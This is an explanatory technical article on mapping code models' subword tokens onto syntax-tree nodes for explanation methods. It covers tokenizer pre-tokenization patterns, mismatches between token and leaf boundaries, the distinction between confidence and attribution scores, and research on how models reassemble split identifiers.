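# Matching subword tokens to syntax trees when explaining code models

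## What does an explanation of a code model score, and in what units?

Code models are large language models that read and write source code. They complete functions, repair bugs, translate programs between languages and summarise programs. To explain a model's behaviour, researchers often compute a score for each subword token in its input or output, then colour the text by those scores. Subword tokens are the short fragments of text that the model works with, and one may be half of a variable's name. A programming language has its own units, such as names, operators and statements, which a parser (the program that works out the structure of source code) arranges in a tree. Matching subword tokens to syntax trees means using that tree to turn token scores into scores for units that a programmer would recognise.

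### One line of Python in three forms

Take the header of a small Python function:

```
def add_numbers(a, b):
```

As plain text it is 22 characters, two of them spaces. A model receives something else. Hugging Face's *Training a new tokenizer from an old one*, a lesson in the company's course on language models, runs the line through the tokenizer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The result is ten subword tokens (␣ stands for a space that belongs to a token):

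```
def | ␣add | _ | n | umbers | ( | a | , | ␣b | ):
```

A model reads and writes in subword tokens, which are pieces of text from its fixed vocabulary. A common way to build the vocabulary is byte-pair encoding, which *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) adapted from a data compression technique. The procedure starts with single characters. It counts how often each pair of neighbouring symbols occurs in a large body of text, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and adds it to the vocabulary. It repeats these steps for a preset number of merges. If `e` followed by `r` is the most frequent pair, `er` enters the vocabulary, and a later merge may join it with `s` to form `ers`.

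This procedure depends only on frequency, so GPT-2's tokenizer can split the same word differently in different places. In the example function's docstring (the description under its header), "numbers" follows a space and is a single token, `␣numbers`, but in the function's name it follows an underscore and becomes two tokens, `n` and `umbers`. Hugging Face then trained a new tokenizer on about 412,000 Python functions. It split the name into `␣add`, `_` and `numbers`, and reduced the whole function from 36 tokens to 27. The `):` at the end of the header was still one token.

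Python itself first divides the line by lexing, which groups the characters into grammar tokens, the units that the language defines: identifiers (names such as `add_numbers`), keywords (`def`), literals (numbers and strings written out in the code), and operators and delimiters. According to the *Lexical analysis* chapter of Python's reference manual, spaces within a line separate grammar tokens but are not tokens, so `+a` and `+ a` both give `+` and `a`. The header has eight grammar tokens, not counting the one that marks the end of the line: `def`, `add_numbers`, `(`, `a`, `,`, `b`, `)` and `:`. Li, Deng and Nie (2025) call these PL tokens (for programming language) in *TOKDRIFT*, a study of how sensitive code models are to tokenization, and contrast them with LLM tokens. Adding a space between PL tokens on a line of valid code leaves them unchanged, but it can change the LLM tokens.

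The second step is parsing. The parser combines the grammar tokens, according to the rules of the grammar, into a syntax tree:

```
function_definition
├── def                        0–3
├── identifier  add_numbers    4–15
├── parameters                 15–21
│   ├── (                      15–16
│   ├── identifier  a          16–17
│   ├── ,                      17–18
│   ├── identifier  b          19–20
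│   └── )                      20–21
├── :                          21–22
└── block  (the function's body, on the lines below)
```

A node with no children is a leaf, and each leaf covers one grammar token. Expressions, statements and whole functions are above the leaves. The numbers are text offsets, so `add_numbers` begins after the fourth character and ends after the fifteenth. *Getting started with tree-sitter* (2021) shows a tree of the same shape for the function `add_four`, though the printout omits the punctuation.

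Much of the research on explaining code models relies on Tree-sitter, a parser library. *Basic Parsing*, a page of its documentation, calls the library's output a concrete syntax tree, which has a node for every grammar token, including commas and parentheses. An abstract syntax tree (AST) leaves such details out. A program can get something close to an AST from Tree-sitter by visiting only the "named" nodes. In an `if` statement, for example, the condition and the body are named nodes, while `if`, `(` and `)` are anonymous. Python's built-in `ast` module builds a true AST.

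Most papers on code models say AST when they mean Tree-sitter's concrete tree. *Evaluating and Explaining Large Language Models for Code Using Syntactic Structures* (Palacio, Velasco and colleagues, 2023) matches the subword token `(` to a leaf `(`, which a strictly abstract tree would not have. The usage is harmless as long as the reader knows which tree is meant, but the choice of tree affects scoring. Every subword token has a score, and an abstract tree has no leaf for the scores of brackets and commas. Tokens can be matched to nodes because the positions of both refer to the same text. Tree-sitter counts positions in bytes, which agree with character positions in plain English code but not after an accented letter.

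### Confidence scores and attribution scores

A confidence score is the probability that the model gave to a token of the code. At each position the model computes a raw number z for every entry in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

*TokenScope* (Esmaeili and Fard, 2026), a tool for inspecting code generation, uses the term for the probability of the token that the model generated. Palacio, Velasco and colleagues also apply the same calculation to code that a person wrote. They feed the model existing Python functions and look up the probability of each actual next token. Their example is a function that counts a character in a string. The comma between its two parameters has a score of 0.5 and the opening parenthesis before them has 0.07, so the comma was much easier for the model to predict.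 These scores don't show which earlier text led to the prediction.

An attribution score is an estimate of how much an input token contributed to a given output. Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, give the example of a prompt that asks for code to sort a list. If removing the word "sort" makes the model write something completely different, the word was important to the original output and gets a high score.

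People mix up confidence and attribution partly because both can appear on the same line of code. Suppose a model reads the header above and continues with `return a + b`. The final `b` has a confidence score, say 0.9. The `b` in the header has an attribution score for that final `b`, and so do `def`, `umbers` and every other earlier token. Confidence is one number per token, while an attribution score depends on both an input token and an output. A high value of one implies nothing about the other. The model could be nearly certain of the final `b` because of the header, or because functions with "add" in their names often end this way.

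*Towards More Trustworthy and Interpretable LLMs for Code through Syntax-Grounded Explanations* (Palacio, Rodriguez-Cardenas et al., 2024) presents ASTrust, a method that assigns confidence scores to syntax nodes, and proposes confidence as a proxy for the model's reasoning process. This is a weak proxy, because a low probability is a reason to check a piece of code but doesn't explain why the model wrote it. The paper also describes ASTrust as estimating whether the predicted syntax elements are correct, which is closer to what a probability can support.

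The words "explainability" and "interpretability" don't help distinguish the two. The 2023 paper uses them interchangeably. The 2024 paper reserves "explainability" for work on a model's inner mechanisms, while Vitale and colleagues use it for methods that treat the model as a closed box. It is safer to look at what a method computes than at what it is called.

### How attribution methods get their numbers

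Gradient methods measure how much the output would change if the numbers the model uses to represent an input token changed very slightly. Integrated gradients, a widely used version, averages these sensitivities along a path from a neutral input (such as a row of blank tokens) to the real one, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two inputs.

Removal methods delete or mask part of the input, run the model again and measure how much the output changes. LIME does this for many randomly altered copies of the input, fits a simple model, such as a linear one, to the results, and uses that model's weights as the scores.

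Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. Here each token is a player, and its score is the average change in the output when it joins the tokens added before it, across every order in which the tokens could be added. The ten tokens in the example line already form 1,024 subsets, and a prompt of realistic length forms too many for an exact calculation, so tools such as TokenSHAP use a random sample of subsets.

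A transformer, the usual architecture for code models, computes attention weights, which are numbers that set how strongly each position draws on the others. Esmaeili and Fard average the attention that a token receives from all later tokens, call the result attention mass, and read it as the token's continuing influence on the generation. They also call attention alone "an incomplete proxy" for how a model decides. That caution should apply to attention mass too, since a weight measures how much one position drew on another but not what later layers did with that information.

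Some explanations give a rationale instead of a list of scores. A rationale is the smallest set of input tokens that is enough for the model to make the same prediction. CodeQ, a method that Vitale and colleagues review, searches for rationales in code.

Methods based on gradients or attention require access to the model's internals. LIME and TokenSHAP need only its outputs, so they also work on commercial models available only through an API.

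### Why programmers want larger units

Vitale and colleagues compare two ways of displaying attributions for the same prompt, which asks for code that deals with vowels. The first uses the default unit, the subword token, and the attribution is spread so thinly that it is hard to tell which instruction mattered. The second groups the tokens into parts of the prompt, such as the task description, the rule about upper and lower case, and the definition of the vowels, and it shows that the last requirement has almost no attribution. A developer can infer that either the model ignored that requirement, in which case the code may be wrong, or the requirement was unnecessary. When the input is source code, they suggest grouping tokens by program structures such as method signatures and blocks.

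The argument for larger units also applies when the score is the model's confidence. In the counting function from the 2023 paper, the model's tokenizer splits the parameter name `character` into `char` and `acter`. A low probability on `acter` is of little use to a programmer. The ASTrust paper aims for messages such as a warning that the type of the `character` parameter may be wrong because the model's confidence there was low. It argues that programmers already describe code through its syntax, and cites a line of numpy documentation that explains a function by the array it converts.

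The argument against scoring meaning directly, with units such as "the part that handles empty input", is that people interpret the meaning of code in widely different ways, so a method built on it could easily produce wrong explanations. With a syntax tree, anyone who runs the same parser gets the same nodes, but someone still has to choose which level to look at. TokenScope offers five levels (token, expression, statement, line and block). ASTrust also groups the nodes into ten broader, hand-made categories, so the token `if` belongs to a leaf `if`, then to an `if_statement`, and finally to a category called Decisions.

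### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation in familiar units is easier to believe, whether or not it is correct. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. For scores on code, faithfulness in practice means how well the scores match what the output depends on. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible even when the model's prediction is wrong.

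Suppose a model summarises the example function as one that adds two numbers, but relies on the name `add_numbers` and would write the same summary if the body subtracted. An explanation that gives nearly all the credit to `a + b` in the body would be unfaithful, yet most programmers would find it plausible because they would have looked there themselves. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* warns that this combination may be the worst case, since the reader has no reason to doubt the explanation. Changing the body and running the model again would expose the error, but asking programmers whether they like the explanation would not.

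A confidence score on a single token is the model's own output, so faithfulness becomes a concern only when someone presents the score as the reason for the prediction rather than as a probability.

Merging the scores of `␣add`, `_`, `n` and `umbers` into one score for `add_numbers` will usually make an explanation more plausible, because it refers to something a programmer can name. Whether the merged score is also faithful depends on how the method assigns tokens to nodes and combines their scores, and only experiments on the model can test that.

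## Where do a tokenizer's boundaries and a parser's boundaries disagree?

Many subword tokens lie inside a single leaf of the syntax tree, but others cover two or three leaves, and some consist of text that has no leaf. These exceptions make it harder to assign token scores to the tree's nodes. If every token lay inside one leaf, we could group the tokens by leaf and would only have to choose a formula for combining the scores in each group.

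### Kinds of mismatch

The most familiar mismatch is an identifier split into several tokens. *CodeBPE* (Chirkova and Troshin, 2023), a study of ways to tokenize source code, gives the example of `isInstantiated`, which byte-pair encoding splits into `isIn`, `stanti` and `ated`. The parser treats the whole name as one leaf, so the syntax tree doesn't contain even the division a programmer would make, into "is" and "Instantiated". All three tokens lie inside that leaf, so their scores clearly belong to it.

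A token that crosses a boundary is harder to place because its text belongs to two or more leaves. For example, GPT-2 produces the token `):` at the end of `def add_numbers(a, b):`. The parenthesis belongs to the parameter list and the colon to the function definition, so the smallest node that contains the whole token is the entire function. *Are you going to finish that?* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the last three characters of `def main():` can form a single token. That token, `():`, covers three leaves.

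A token can also contain one leaf and part of the next. Li and colleagues show a call to a function named `factorial`, written after a dot, which the tokenizer splits into `.factor` and `ial`. The parser makes the dot one leaf and the name another, so neither token matches a leaf, and `factor` shares its score with the dot.

Tokenizers usually join a space to the word after it, as in `␣add`. No leaf covers the space, but the token still touches only one leaf, so adjusting offsets is mostly enough to match them. Indentation is harder to match. In the Hugging Face lesson's example function, the line `return a + b` begins with four spaces. GPT-2 makes separate tokens of the preceding line break and each of the first three spaces, and joins the fourth space to `return`. *Token Alignment via Character Matching for Subword Completion* (2024) reports that StarCoder, an open code model, often puts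 a line break and the spaces after it into one token. Such a token is only layout in Java, but Python uses indentation to determine which statements belong to a block, so there the token may well influence the model's output, even though Tree-sitter's tree has no visible leaf for it.

Comments and strings have the opposite problem: one unit of the language holds a whole sentence. An ordinary string is a single grammar token in Python, and a comment is a single leaf in Tree-sitter's tree. GPT-2 divides the docstring of the example function into 14 tokens:

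```
␣""" | Add | ␣the | ␣two | ␣numbers | ␣` | a | ` | ␣and | ␣` | b | ` | ." | ""
```

A single score for the whole docstring would hide which word mattered, and the reader may want to know that. The mismatches also depend on the parser. Tree-sitter's current Python grammar gives a string separate leaves for the opening quotation marks, the content and the closing marks, so the token `."` crosses the boundary between the content and the closing marks. Python's `ast` module discards comments, so the scores of comment tokens have no corresponding node.

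Finally, a tokenizer can split a single character. GPT-2's tokenizer works on bytes, and UTF-8, the usual encoding for text, uses three bytes for a common Chinese character. Python allows such characters in names as well as in strings. The tokenizer splits the greeting 你好 into four tokens, with each character's first two bytes in one token and its third in the next. The boundary between those two tokens falls inside the character, so software that works with character offsets can't represent it.

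### How the boundaries arise

Before byte-pair encoding begins, most tokenizers run a pre-tokenizer, which cuts the text into pieces according to a regular expression (a pattern that describes sequences of characters). *Lossless Tokenizer via Byte-level BPE with Tiktoken* (2023) reproduces the encoding function from tiktoken, OpenAI's tokenizer library, and the order of operations is plain from the code:

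1. The function cuts the text into pieces that match the pattern.
2. It converts each piece to bytes.
3. It merges the bytes within each piece, using the merges that the tokenizer learned from frequency.

No merge ever joins two pieces. The pattern therefore determines which characters could share a token, and frequency determines which of them do.

Dagan, Synnaeve and Rozière (2024), in *Getting the most out of your tokenizer for pre-training and domain adaptation*, set out the patterns of GPT-2 and GPT-4 part by part. For code, the important difference is in the part that matches words:

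```
GPT-2:   ␣?\p{L}+
GPT-4:   [^\r\n\p{L}\p{N}]?+\p{L}+
```

Here `\p{L}` is any letter, `\p{N}` is any digit, and a final `+` means one or more. GPT-2's version matches a run of letters with at most one space before it. GPT-4's version accepts at most one character of almost any kind before the letters, as long as it isn't a letter, a digit or a line break. A dot, an opening parenthesis, an underscore or a tab can all take that place. Applied to the example header, with its line break included, the two patterns give these pieces:

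```
GPT-2:   def | ␣add | _ | numbers | ( | a | , | ␣b | ): | ⏎
GPT-4:   def | ␣add | _numbers | (a | , | ␣b | ):⏎
```

GPT-2's pattern splits text into pieces, and the tokenizer can still divide a piece such as `numbers` into the tokens `n` and `umbers`. But it can never produce `(a` or `.factor` as a token, however often they occurred in its training data, while a tokenizer with GPT-4's pattern can. Both patterns keep runs of symbols together, so either tokenizer can produce `):`. With GPT-4's pattern, a run of symbols can also include the line break after it.

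Under both GPT-2's and GPT-4's patterns, a symbol can't follow a letter within a piece, so a name may share a token with the symbol before it but not with the symbol after it. Letters and digits never share a piece either, so the variable `x1` is always at least two tokens. GPT-4's pattern also limits a run of digits to three, which splits the literal `1000` into `100` and `0`, while GPT-2's sets no limit.

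Both patterns also have a part that matches English contractions such as "don't", and it applies to code too. In the Python literal `b'test'`, it matches the opening quotation mark together with the first letter of the content, so the pieces are `b`, `'t`, `est` and `'`.

Other models use these rules or modified versions of them. A comment in the source code of *tiktoken 3.5.1*, a third-party Rust library, groups Llama 3 with GPT-4's pattern and describes Qwen2's as identical except that it takes digits one at a time. OpenAI's later pattern for GPT-4o also starts a new piece where a capital follows a lowercase letter, so `addTwoNumbers` becomes `add`, `Two` and `Numbers`. According to Li and colleagues, DeepSeek-Coder uses splits designed for code, while CodeQwen1.5 has no pre-tokenization.

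Within the limits set by the pattern, frequency determines which strings become single tokens. `.split` and `.join` are good candidates because, as Chirkova and Troshin observe, such names nearly always follow a dot in Python. A rarer call such as `.factorial` is split into several tokens. These frequencies also depend on the tokenizer's training data. *From Where Words Come* (2026) finds vocabulary entries in StarCoder2 and other code models that rarely appeared in the models' own training data, and attributes them to overfitting when the tokenizer was built.

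### Why tokenizers allow tokens that cross leaves

A tokenizer can avoid most of these crossings. Chirkova and Troshin's baseline tokenizer split code at spaces and made every punctuation mark except the underscore a separate token. Even this doesn't reproduce the parser's units, since an operator such as `==` is one leaf but two tokens. Chirkova and Troshin then relaxed the rules in steps and trained a 140-million-parameter model on Python and Java at each step.

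Allowing punctuation marks to join into one token, as in `]):`, shortened the average sequence by 17%, from 97 tokens to 80.7, without lowering performance on any of the tasks tested. Letting dots join names as well shortened sequences by 23%, but made the model significantly worse at generating Java. With no restrictions, `for i in range` could be one token and sequences were 40% shorter. That version was significantly worse than the baseline at translating and generating code, but better at recognising functions that do the same thing.

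Shorter sequences make a model faster and let it read more code at once, which is a strong incentive to let tokens cross leaf boundaries. Dagan and colleagues found the same trade-off in a larger model. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter code model with several 32,000-entry tokenizers and tested it on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. Without pre-tokenization, the tokenizer needed 31% fewer tokens for code than Llama's, but the model solved only 18.8% of the problems at the first attempt. With GPT-4's pre-tokenization pattern, the reduction was 19% and the model solved 21.2%. With a stricter pattern, which prevents a dot or a tab from starting a word token, the reduction was 14% and the model solved 22.2%.

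The gap between the last two is one percentage point, too small to show that respecting the grammar helps the model. But it suggests that a tokenizer closer to the parser's units would not lower quality much. Such a tokenizer would produce longer token sequences, which developers of large models have mostly chosen to avoid.

### One name, two models

Because vocabularies and patterns differ, the same name can have a different number of scores in each model. Dipongkor, Yao and Moran (2025) report in *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models* that DeepSeek-Coder splits `addTwoNumbers` into four tokens (`add`, `Two`, `Num`, `bers`) and Code Llama splits it into three (`add`, `Two`, `Numbers`). A parser treats the whole name as one leaf.

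This came up in a study that fine-tuned models to identify the author of a piece of code. The study used integrated gradients to find the 30% of features that mattered most to each prediction, and different models relied on different features for the same author. The study attributes this to the tokenizers, which is plausible, since a name takes up one place in the ranking for each token it is split into. But the two models also differ in size, training data and fine-tuning method, and the study didn't vary the tokenizer on its own. Some of the disagreement may come from the models having learned different things.

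Comparing raw token scores between models is therefore risky even on identical code, and even within one model family. Li and colleagues found that Llama 3 and Llama 4 share less than half of their vocabulary. Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Coder are an exception because their tokenizers are identical.

### One model, two ways of writing the code

Within a single model, the division can change when the program doesn't. Li and colleagues built a set of rewrites that alter spacing or naming style and leave the program's behaviour intact. Four of their examples show what happens to the tokens:

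| Change to the code | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|
| Space after a dot | `.factor`, `ial` | `.`, `␣factorial` |
| Space between two closing parentheses | `.toCharArray`, `())` | `.toCharArray`, `()`, `␣)` |
| `sortedLst` renamed `sorted_lst` | `␣sorted`, `L`, `st` | `␣sorted`, `_lst` |
| `triangle_area` in capitals | `␣triangle`, `_area` | `␣TRI`, `ANGLE`, `_AREA` |

In the first row, a single space turns two misaligned tokens into two that match the leaves exactly. The space stops the dot from joining the letters, and `␣factorial`, with its leading space, is common enough to have its own vocabulary entry.

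In the second row, the space fixes only part of the mismatch. The token `())` closes two different calls, and the space separates the outer parenthesis from the inner pair. But `.toCharArray` still covers a dot and a name, and `()` still covers two leaves.

The naming changes don't affect the number of leaves in the syntax tree, but they do change how many tokens a leaf contains. Putting `triangle_area` in capitals takes it from two tokens to three, so a formula that sums token scores would add one more number for the same variable. These changes sometimes alter the model's answer too, which raises the separate question of whether the model treats a name as a unit.

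### How common the crossings are

Nobody appears to have published what share of subword tokens in code cross leaf boundaries. The closest measurement is from Xu and colleagues, who took 200 snippets in each of six programming languages and counted how often the right edge of a punctuation mark fell inside a token. For six of the seven tokenizers they tested, the rate was between 50% and 68% in every language, and was highest in Python, at 64% to 68%. The seventh, Google's Gemma tokenizer, had rates of 16% to 33%.

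Llama 3, Qwen 3 and OLMo 2 had identical rates in each of the six languages, but different rates for Chinese and German text. A shared pattern and shared merges for punctuation would explain the identical rates.

These percentages measure the share of punctuation marks whose right-hand edge falls inside a token, not the share of tokens that cross leaves. In the example header, one of GPT-2's ten tokens crosses a boundary, which is 10%. One of the header's five punctuation marks, counting the underscore, has its right-hand edge inside a token, so the measure of Xu and colleagues would give 20%. Their count also includes edges that the parser doesn't recognise as boundaries. One of their test cases stops between the two underscores at the start of `__init__`, which is inside a single identifier, and the middle of `==` would also count. The figures are best read as an upper limit on how often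 a punctuation mark shares its token with the next leaf. Even so, with rates above 50%, a method that assumes each token has one leaf will probably go wrong many times in an ordinary function.

### Cutting the code at the leaves

Splitting the code at the parser's boundaries and tokenizing each leaf separately keeps tokens from crossing those boundaries, but the model was trained on text tokenized in the usual way. If `):` is normally one token, a `)` on its own is evidence to the model that a colon does not come next.

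Xu and colleagues tested what happens when a prompt ends inside a token by asking models to repeat a short program, with the beginning of the answer already supplied. Qwen3-32B continued correctly 88% of the time when the supplied part ended at a token boundary, but only 5% of the time when it ended after a punctuation mark in the middle of a token. The probability of the correct next token fell by a factor of more than a thousand, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. Indentation causes the same problem. *Token Alignment via Character Matching for Subword Completion* reports that StarCoder scored 27.2% on a set of JavaScript problems when prompts ended in a line break that would normally share a token with the spaces after it. With a method that corrects for the forced boundary, it scored 44.0%.

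Confidence scores computed on code split at the syntax tree's leaves would therefore be misleading. The colon after `)` would get a low score only because it was split in an unfamiliar way. Attribution scores may be less affected, because Xu and colleagues cite evidence that models can still interpret unusually split text when it appears only as input.

Exact methods avoid the distortion by considering every token sequence that could cover the given text. With one of them, ByteSampler, Qwen3-32B reached 100% on the repetition task for code, using about one extra run of the model per prompt. However, that test involved continuing a prompt, not scoring each leaf of a finished program. Most explanation tools keep the model's own tokens and handle the crossings when they match tokens to nodes.

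## Does the model treat an identifier as one unit?

Merging the scores of `␣add`, `_`, `n` and `umbers` makes most sense if the model processes `add_numbers` as one unit. Experiments on English words suggest that models usually combine the fragments of a split word within their first few layers. The evidence for identifiers is less direct, and how a tokenizer splits a name seems to affect some of a model's answers.

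### Same program, different tokens

If a model recovered the same units however the tokenizer divided the code, extra spaces should rarely change its answers. TokDrift tests this with rewrites that turn tokens such as `.factor` and `ial` into `.` and `␣factorial`. The figures below come from the version that Li and colleagues posted in October 2025. The abstract of their July 2026 version, in the proceedings of ACL, a leading computational linguistics conference, has the same conclusions but no percentages.

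The study covers nine models, three sizes each of Llama 3, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder, ranging from 1.3 to 70 billion parameters. Its eight benchmarks contain 1,546 problems in Java and Python. The models had to fix bugs, translate programs from one language to the other, or summarise programs. A summary can't be run against tests, so in the summary task the model wrote code from its own summary, and that code was tested.

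Six of the 24 rewrite rules change the naming style of identifiers, and the other 18 insert a space between neighbouring grammar tokens. Li and colleagues applied one rule at a time, wherever it fitted, and compared each model's answers before and after. The models always output the most probable next token, so none of the differences came from random sampling.

The main measure is sensitivity:

Sensitivity = (1 / |X′|) Σ |after(x) − before(x)|

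X′ is the set of problems whose code the rule changes. The values "before" and "after" are 1 if the model's answer passes all the tests and 0 if it doesn't. Sensitivity is the share of affected problems where the answer flips from right to wrong or wrong to right. Many of these flips would not show up in accuracy alone. If five of 100 answers become wrong and four others become correct, accuracy falls by one point, but sensitivity is 9%.

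On average, sensitivity was 9.26% for the naming rules and 8.29% for the spacing rules. The changes could raise or lower accuracy. For example, adding a space between the dot and the name in Java code lowered the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 by 6.3 points but raised that of DeepSeek-Coder 33B by 2.1 points. The largest model in each family was the least sensitive to spacing, but size made no significant difference to naming sensitivity.

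Li and colleagues also separated the problems in which at least one identifier's fragments changed from those in which none did. They ignored spaces and underscores for this purpose. If `max` and `_val` became `max` and `Val`, the fragments would count as the same, while `sorted`, `L`, `st` becoming `sorted`, `_lst` is a change. The table gives the sensitivity of the largest model in each family:

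| Model | Naming rules, same fragments | Naming rules, changed fragments | Spacing rules, same fragments | Spacing rules, changed fragments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 8.13% | 11.21% | 7.24% | 11.89% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 6.58% | 10.57% | 5.09% | 7.37% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 6.61% | 10.82% | 5.80% | 7.12% |

This comparison is more informative here than the averages. Between 5% and 8% of answers flipped even when every name kept its fragments, which means much of the sensitivity is unrelated to how names are divided. In the "changed" group, where at least one name had new fragments, the flip rate was one to five percentage points higher. Some of that gap may come from the programs themselves, because longer programs have more names and are more likely to be in this group, and their answers may be easier to flip for other reasons.

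### Unfamiliar tokens or unfamiliar code?

A rewrite that changes the tokens also changes the text, usually into something programmers seldom write. Li and colleagues used GitHub's search to estimate how often each form appears in Java, and counted 144 million uses of `()` but only 195,000 of `( )`, or 0.14% as many. Splitting `()` was one of the rules that changed the most answers. The models may have changed their answers because they had rarely seen such code, and might have done so with any tokenizer.

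Rarity doesn't explain the whole pattern. A dot followed by a space and a name was 16% as common as the usual form in Java and 38% as common in Python, yet this rule was also among the three most disruptive. However, the search probably also matched sentences in comments, where a space and a word normally follow a full stop, so both percentages may be too high.

It is hard to tell by rewriting code whether a model is reacting to new tokens or to rarer text. Byte-pair encoding makes `()` a token because it is frequent, so a rewrite that splits it will nearly always produce rarer text. Li and colleagues have no frequency counts for the naming rules, which can also change what a name suggests. Java and Python programmers write constants in capitals, so `TRIANGLE_AREA` suggests a fixed value, while `triangle_area` suggests a variable. A model that reacts to the capitals may be responding to that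 misleading hint rather than to the new tokens.

Li and colleagues also examined hidden states in Qwen2.5-Coder 32B. A hidden state is the list of numbers a model keeps for each token position and updates at every layer. They measured how similar the hidden state at the last token of each rewritten stretch was before and after the rewrite. The similarity was almost zero at the input, rose in the middle layers and fell again at the output. It stayed low even in the middle layers for two rules, one that puts a space inside `()` and one that puts a space between `)` and a dot.

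They conclude that the problem originates in the early embeddings, the vectors that first represent each token in the model. The low similarity at the input is weak evidence for this, since different vocabulary entries normally start with different vectors whether or not the difference causes harm. The rise in similarity in the middle layers is more informative, because it suggests that the model usually comes to represent the two versions of the code more similarly.

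### How models reassemble split words

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, studied this process in English. They took words that have their own vocabulary entry, such as "cats", and fed them to the model in pieces, such as `ca` and `ts`. They then looked for the vocabulary entry closest to the last piece's hidden state at each layer. In Llama 2 7B (2023), that entry was the original word more than 80% of the time at the best layer, and for 93% of the words it was the original in at least one layer.

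Words that the tokenizer always splits have no vocabulary entry to compare with, so Kaplan and colleagues copied the last fragment's hidden state into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat a word twice. The model had never received such a vector as input, but it reproduced the whole word in 64% of cases when the vector came from around the fifth to seventh layer. For 23% of the words, no layer's vector produced the right word, so the model often reassembles split words, but not always.

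The model also uses the words it has reassembled. Kaplan and colleagues split country names into pieces and asked the model for each country's capital, and it was right 88% of the time. Accuracy fell to 41% when they cancelled the few internal updates that carried the country's full name, and to 74% when they cancelled the same number of random updates.

In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) traced how a model combines a word's fragments. They ran the model on "poor", split into `po` and `or`, and on "error", split into `err` and `or`. They then copied the output of one attention block at the position of `or` from the first run into the second. The second run's hidden state ended up close to the one for "poor", although the model had read `err`. Attention had carried information from the first fragment to the last, and the feed-forward block of the same layer then combined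 it with the last fragment's own vector.

The same two steps appeared in all twelve models they tested. In longer words, the middle fragments pass information along. For words split into five tokens, disturbing all the middle positions reduced the quality of the reassembled word by up to 21%.

A split that follows the parts of a word can be harder for the model than one that looks arbitrary. Llama 2 7B handled "advanced" well as `ad` and `vanced`. When it was given `advance` and `d`, it predicted continuations such as "raft", apparently treating the `d` as the start of a new word. This is a reason not to judge an identifier's tokenization by eye.

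These results may not carry over to identifiers, because a name such as `add_numbers` is more like a short phrase than a word. Busigin and Pinter needed an intact version of each word for comparison, so they could use only words that also exist as single tokens. They leave open whether words that are always split work the same way. Kaplan and colleagues did test such words, but in text from Wikipedia.

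Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence on longer units in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*. They trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from hidden states, to identify the current token and its neighbours. At the last token of a split word, the probes quickly lost the ability to identify that token and the ones before it. The same happened at the end of names such as "Star Wars". Information about the individual tokens seems to fade as the model forms a representation of the whole.

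Feucht and colleagues used this erasure to divide documents into the model's units. For Llama 2 7B on Wikipedia text, 45% of the recovered units were words split across tokens or named entities. For Llama 3 8B, only 5% were, and many of the units were longer expressions or chunks of code. The method missed nearly all the split words in the documents, so its list is a poor guide to the units a model has. But the results suggest that a model's units can be larger than an identifier, so scoring `add_numbers` by itself might still split a unit.

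### Where the scores land

Most current code models process tokens from left to right, so a whole name is available only at its last fragment. The hidden state at `␣add` is computed without access to `numbers`, which comes later. At `umbers`, the hidden state may represent the whole name, and later tokens can then get the name from there without attending to the earlier fragments.

Attention mass and similar scores may then be much higher for `umbers` than for `␣add`, even though "add" influenced the later tokens through `umbers`. Kaplan and colleagues found that a word's second fragment attends strongly to the first for two or three layers, after which the attention drops by up to 90%. Averaging over all the layers would make this brief transfer look unimportant. Merging the fragments' scores at least assigns the total to the right name.

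Gradient methods are less exposed to the problem if they measure sensitivity at the model's input, because the calculation follows the transfer back to `␣add`. Removal methods have a different weakness. Deleting `n` leaves `add_umbers`, which the model may not recognise as the name at all. `n` would then get a high score only because deleting it made the name unrecognisable. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, Llama 2 7B matched only about 40% of misspelled words to the intended word, half the rate for correctly spelled words split into several tokens.

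These are inferences from how reassembly works. None of the three studies computed attribution scores, so the size of the effect on identifiers is unknown. The argument also applies mainly to left-to-right models. In a model that reads in both directions, such as CodeBERT, any fragment can use information from any other.

Confidence scores don't move to the last fragment in this way. The model computes the probability of `umbers` from the hidden state at `n`, before it has processed `umbers`. Reassembling the name at `umbers` therefore affects the model's confidence in the tokens that follow.

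### Evidence that models represent the syntax tree

A model could treat a name as one unit without representing its place in the program. *AST-Probe* (Hernández López et al., 2022) tested whether the hidden states of five older models, including CodeBERT and CodeT5, contain the whole syntax tree for code in Python, JavaScript and Go.

The method turns the tree into lists of numbers and labels. For each pair of neighbouring leaves, it records how high in the tree one must go to find a node that contains both. If the code is `x = 1` followed by `break`, the values are 2 between `x` and `=`, 1 between `=` and `1`, and 3 between `1` and `break`. The largest value marks the boundary between the two statements. Other lists hold the node names. A probe predicts all of these from the hidden states, and an algorithm rebuilds the tree from the predictions.

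Hernández López and colleagues report that the probe could recover syntax trees from all five models. Most of the syntactic information was in the middle layers, and it occupied a small part of the hidden-state space.

This result supports using a syntax tree to organise explanations, but it provides little evidence about split identifiers because the probe uses one vector for each leaf and so starts from whole names. A successful probe also shows only that information is present, and the model may not use that information when it produces an answer. The models tested are also much older than the ones programmers now rely on.

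### Tokenizers closer to the grammar

If the mismatch between tokens and leaves causes errors, a tokenizer that follows the grammar more closely should help. Li and colleagues call for such tokenizers and cite *CodeBPE* as a step in that direction. This overstates the connection, because *CodeBPE* shortened sequences without loss by letting tokens cross more leaves.

They also cite Boundless BPE, a 2025 method by Schmidt and colleagues that removes the fixed pre-tokenization step. They believe this lets a tokenizer learn tokens that correspond to units of syntax or meaning. In code, such a tokenizer could learn a complete identifier as one token, but it could also learn tokens that cover several leaves of the syntax tree.

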